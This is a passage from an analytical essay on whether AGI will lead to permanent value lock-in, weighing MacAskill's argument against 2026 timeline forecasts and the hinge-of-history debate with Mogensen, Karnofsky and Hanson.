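The second is that AGI will probably cause explosive growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases this on the growth of research effort. Worldwide research effort rises by less than 5% a year, but the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans do, the combined total should grow far faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Leaders would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, as if the 13-day Cuban missile crisis had been sped up tenfold and lasted 31 hours.

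Third, MacAskill expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than all the others, because a small lead can soon become decisive if growth keeps accelerating.

The last step is that those in power will try to keep it. They would want surveillance and other controls just to get through the upheaval, since new weapons or highly persuasive ideologies could overturn the order. If they could live indefinitely, even purely selfish rulers would care about the distant future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that AGI could bring so many wars and power shifts within a single lifetime that leaders would need a much more stable society just to survive. Once they had built one, making it last far longer might take little extra effort. They could also build up stability gradually, as in lock-in escape velocity.

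Idealists might want stability too. Libertarians might seek permanent limits on interference with personal freedom, and people unsure of their values might want to protect the conditions for debating them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think disagreement between groups would be a bigger obstacle to stability than cost, because a post-AGI society could be extremely rich.

Four steps that are each fairly likely can still be unlikely to all happen. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 95% chance of arriving, that explosive growth then has a 60% chance, that concentrated power then has a 60% chance, and that someone then has a 50% chance of making that power last. The chance of all four is about 17%. The chance of at least one kind of lock-in would be higher, because a lasting division of space wouldn't require anyone to dominate the world. The final step, making power last, has the least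 evidence, since no past regime came close to lasting a million years.

### What the latest forecasts change

AGI forecasts have changed a lot since MacAskill wrote. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group uses "automated coding" to mean AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had shortened only slightly.

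Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

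The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He distinguishes the date when AI gains a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thinks humanity could realistically pass that point in 2027 but probably won't.

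None of these is a forecast of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not argue that very stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives, since developing AI with the right stabilising features could take longer.

The new forecasts therefore have only a limited effect on MacAskill's estimate, which already assumed a 90% chance of AGI by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase the probability of anything that depends on AGI by at most a ninth, if the later steps stay equally likely. The timing changes more, because events that he expected within the century might begin within a year or two. The mix of outcomes could also change. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. If he is right, takeover might account for more of the fall in variance than MacAskill assumed.

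### Whether one power would pull far ahead

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson accepts that some power could in principle fix everyone's values. But the only scenario he sees that might lead to this is "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it soon surpasses everyone else combined. He has long been sceptical of foom, and he complains that MacAskill mentions slower scenarios without showing how they would lead to the same result. He thinks a world of many competing immortals is just as easy to imagine.

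Karnofsky's reply doesn't require a single self-improving AI. He argues that whoever first automates research might turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries' lead in science and technology. But this requires progress to be roughly a thousand times faster than normal. If a century of progress took a decade, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at the old pace. At the doubled rate that METR estimated for Anthropic, it would equal one year. Even a five-year lead might not be enough to gain permanent control of the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not gain such control. Whether speed alone could concentrate power therefore depends on how much further progress accelerates.

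The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether power will concentrate. If one company speeds up its own research and its rivals don't, the gap between them widens. The American lead in space launch also points towards concentration. But Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Theft would spread the knowledge, although a thief would still need enough chips to use it. Overall, the evidence supports dominance by a few powers more than dominance by one. A few powers could still produce lock-in by dividing up the galaxy in an enforceable agreement, which Karnofsky lists as another way for military competition to end.

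Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century, and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks most of his case holds without it, because even if the future stayed unpredictable for billions of years, this century might be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

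He also argues that this century could be decisive without ending in lock-in. He describes three possible futures: governments that make permanent whatever they choose, competition that the most aggressive beings predictably win, and a world that remains open. He thinks it would be enormously important if events this century determined which of these we get, even if we get the open world. This is true only if the open world lasts. Protecting it permanently would itself be a form of lock-in. Without that protection, by his own version of the waiting argument, an open society would keep running the risk of lock-in, so this century would only have postponed the decision.

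### Too early or too late

The date of lock-in affects which efforts are worthwhile. Suppose lock-in has a constant chance h of happening each year. An effort that starts today takes d years to have any effect, and the effect then has a chance r of disappearing each year. The probability that it is still making a difference when lock-in happens is about

e^(−hd) · h / (h + r)

The first factor is the chance that the effort is ready in time, and the second is the chance that lock-in happens before its effect fades. If it takes ten years to have an effect and the effect fades at 1% a year, the results are:

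| Average wait until lock-in | Chance that the effort still matters |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 3% |
| 10 years | 33% |
| 40 years | 56% |
| 100 years | 45% |
| 1,000 years | 9% |
| 10,000 years | 1% |

The best way to raise the chance that an action's effect is present at lock-in depends on how far away lock-in is. If it is three years away on average, cutting the preparation time from ten years to one raises the chance from 3% to 70%. If it is a thousand years away, preparing faster hardly matters, but making the effect fade ten times more slowly raises the chance from 9% to 50%.

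Some work also has to be done early for political reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of agreements to share power after AGI, which may be possible only while nobody has won yet and nobody knows who will be ahead. Mowshowitz thinks a good plan has to work if the crucial events come in 2027, but must not depend on them coming then. This is sensible because the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved so far between August and November, and could move back as quickly.

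### Whether this is an unusually influential time

If the decisive period is far away, longtermists might do better to save money. 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020) describes the view that people today should mainly prepare for a more important time ahead. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it grows one percentage point faster than the world economy, its share of the economy rises sevenfold over that time.

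The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, takes this to mean that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live, and argues that it is quite unlikely. He measures a time's influence by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it.

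MacAskill's first argument is about base rates. Before looking at any evidence, he thinks, we should treat ourselves as a random sample of everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it is 1 in 100 million, and raising that to 10% would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. A well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three. MacAskill concludes that when an argument seems to show we are this influential, it is more likely that the argument contains a mistake. He counts this against the prediction that superintelligence will soon settle the whole future, because that prediction implies that we are among the most influential people who will ever live.

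Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill has changed the claim. For Parfit, this is a critical time because humanity may not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and fills the galaxy. If we drop that assumption, the future population N is uncertain, and the correct prior is the average of 1/N, not one divided by the average of N. Small values of N then have a large effect. With N in millions, a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last gives a prior of at least

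0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000

This is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure, but raising it to 10% would still take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600. The result also depends heavily on whether we count people or centuries. If we count centuries, a 10% chance that this century is the last gives a prior of at least 10% that it is the most influential one left, because there would be no later century to exceed it.

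MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, did not know how vast the future could be, and accepted slavery. Even in 1970, nobody had thought of nuclear winter. Because people will probably keep learning, he expects later generations to use resources better than we can.

Mogensen thinks the line between spending and investing is too unclear to support MacAskill's argument. MacAskill counts time spent on creating more altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as direct spending. MacAskill also compares how much good direct spending could do at different times, but a donor has to choose between spending and investing now. If the value of investing has risen as fast as the value of spending, that rise gives no reason to wait. This objection is strong, but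 MacAskill's point about ignorance largely stands, because a donor who expects to know much more in thirty years still has some reason to wait.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in two ways. Everyone lives on one planet, so each person has a larger share of total resources than they would in a civilisation spread among the stars. Growth is also too fast to last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth makes it more likely that people will soon invent whichever technologies decide the future. He thinks these facts make it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now.

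The risk of lock-in plays little part in this debate, because MacAskill treats the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in as a separate discount on the future. For a patient donor, that chance may be the most important number. If money is useless after either event and the combined risk is 0.5% a year, the fund whose share of the economy would grow sevenfold in 200 years is worth 2.7 times its original share in expectation. At 3% a year, it is worth about a sixtieth of its original share. A donor who takes the November 2026 forecasts seriously and expects lock-in to follow AGI fairly soon should therefore spend most of the money now, even if later generations would be much wiser.

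MacAskill's 2025 estimate is also hard to reconcile with his earlier doubts. The expected reductions in variance can't add up to more than the total variance, so if this century accounts for a third, at most two later centuries could account for as much. That would make this one of the three most decisive centuries from now on. He has changed his mind unless people have little control over what happens this century or don't know how to use it. Either would reconcile the two views, because his definition of influence depends on both control and the knowledge to use it.

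In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six definitions of the hinge and proposed a seventh, but found that none met all their criteria, which included being useful for decisions. They recommend focusing on specific risks, because strong action can be justified even if this is not the most critical moment in history. This is right for someone deciding whether to work on preventing a coup or a pandemic, but a donor deciding whether to spend a fortune now or leave it to people in 2126 still has to compare the two dates.
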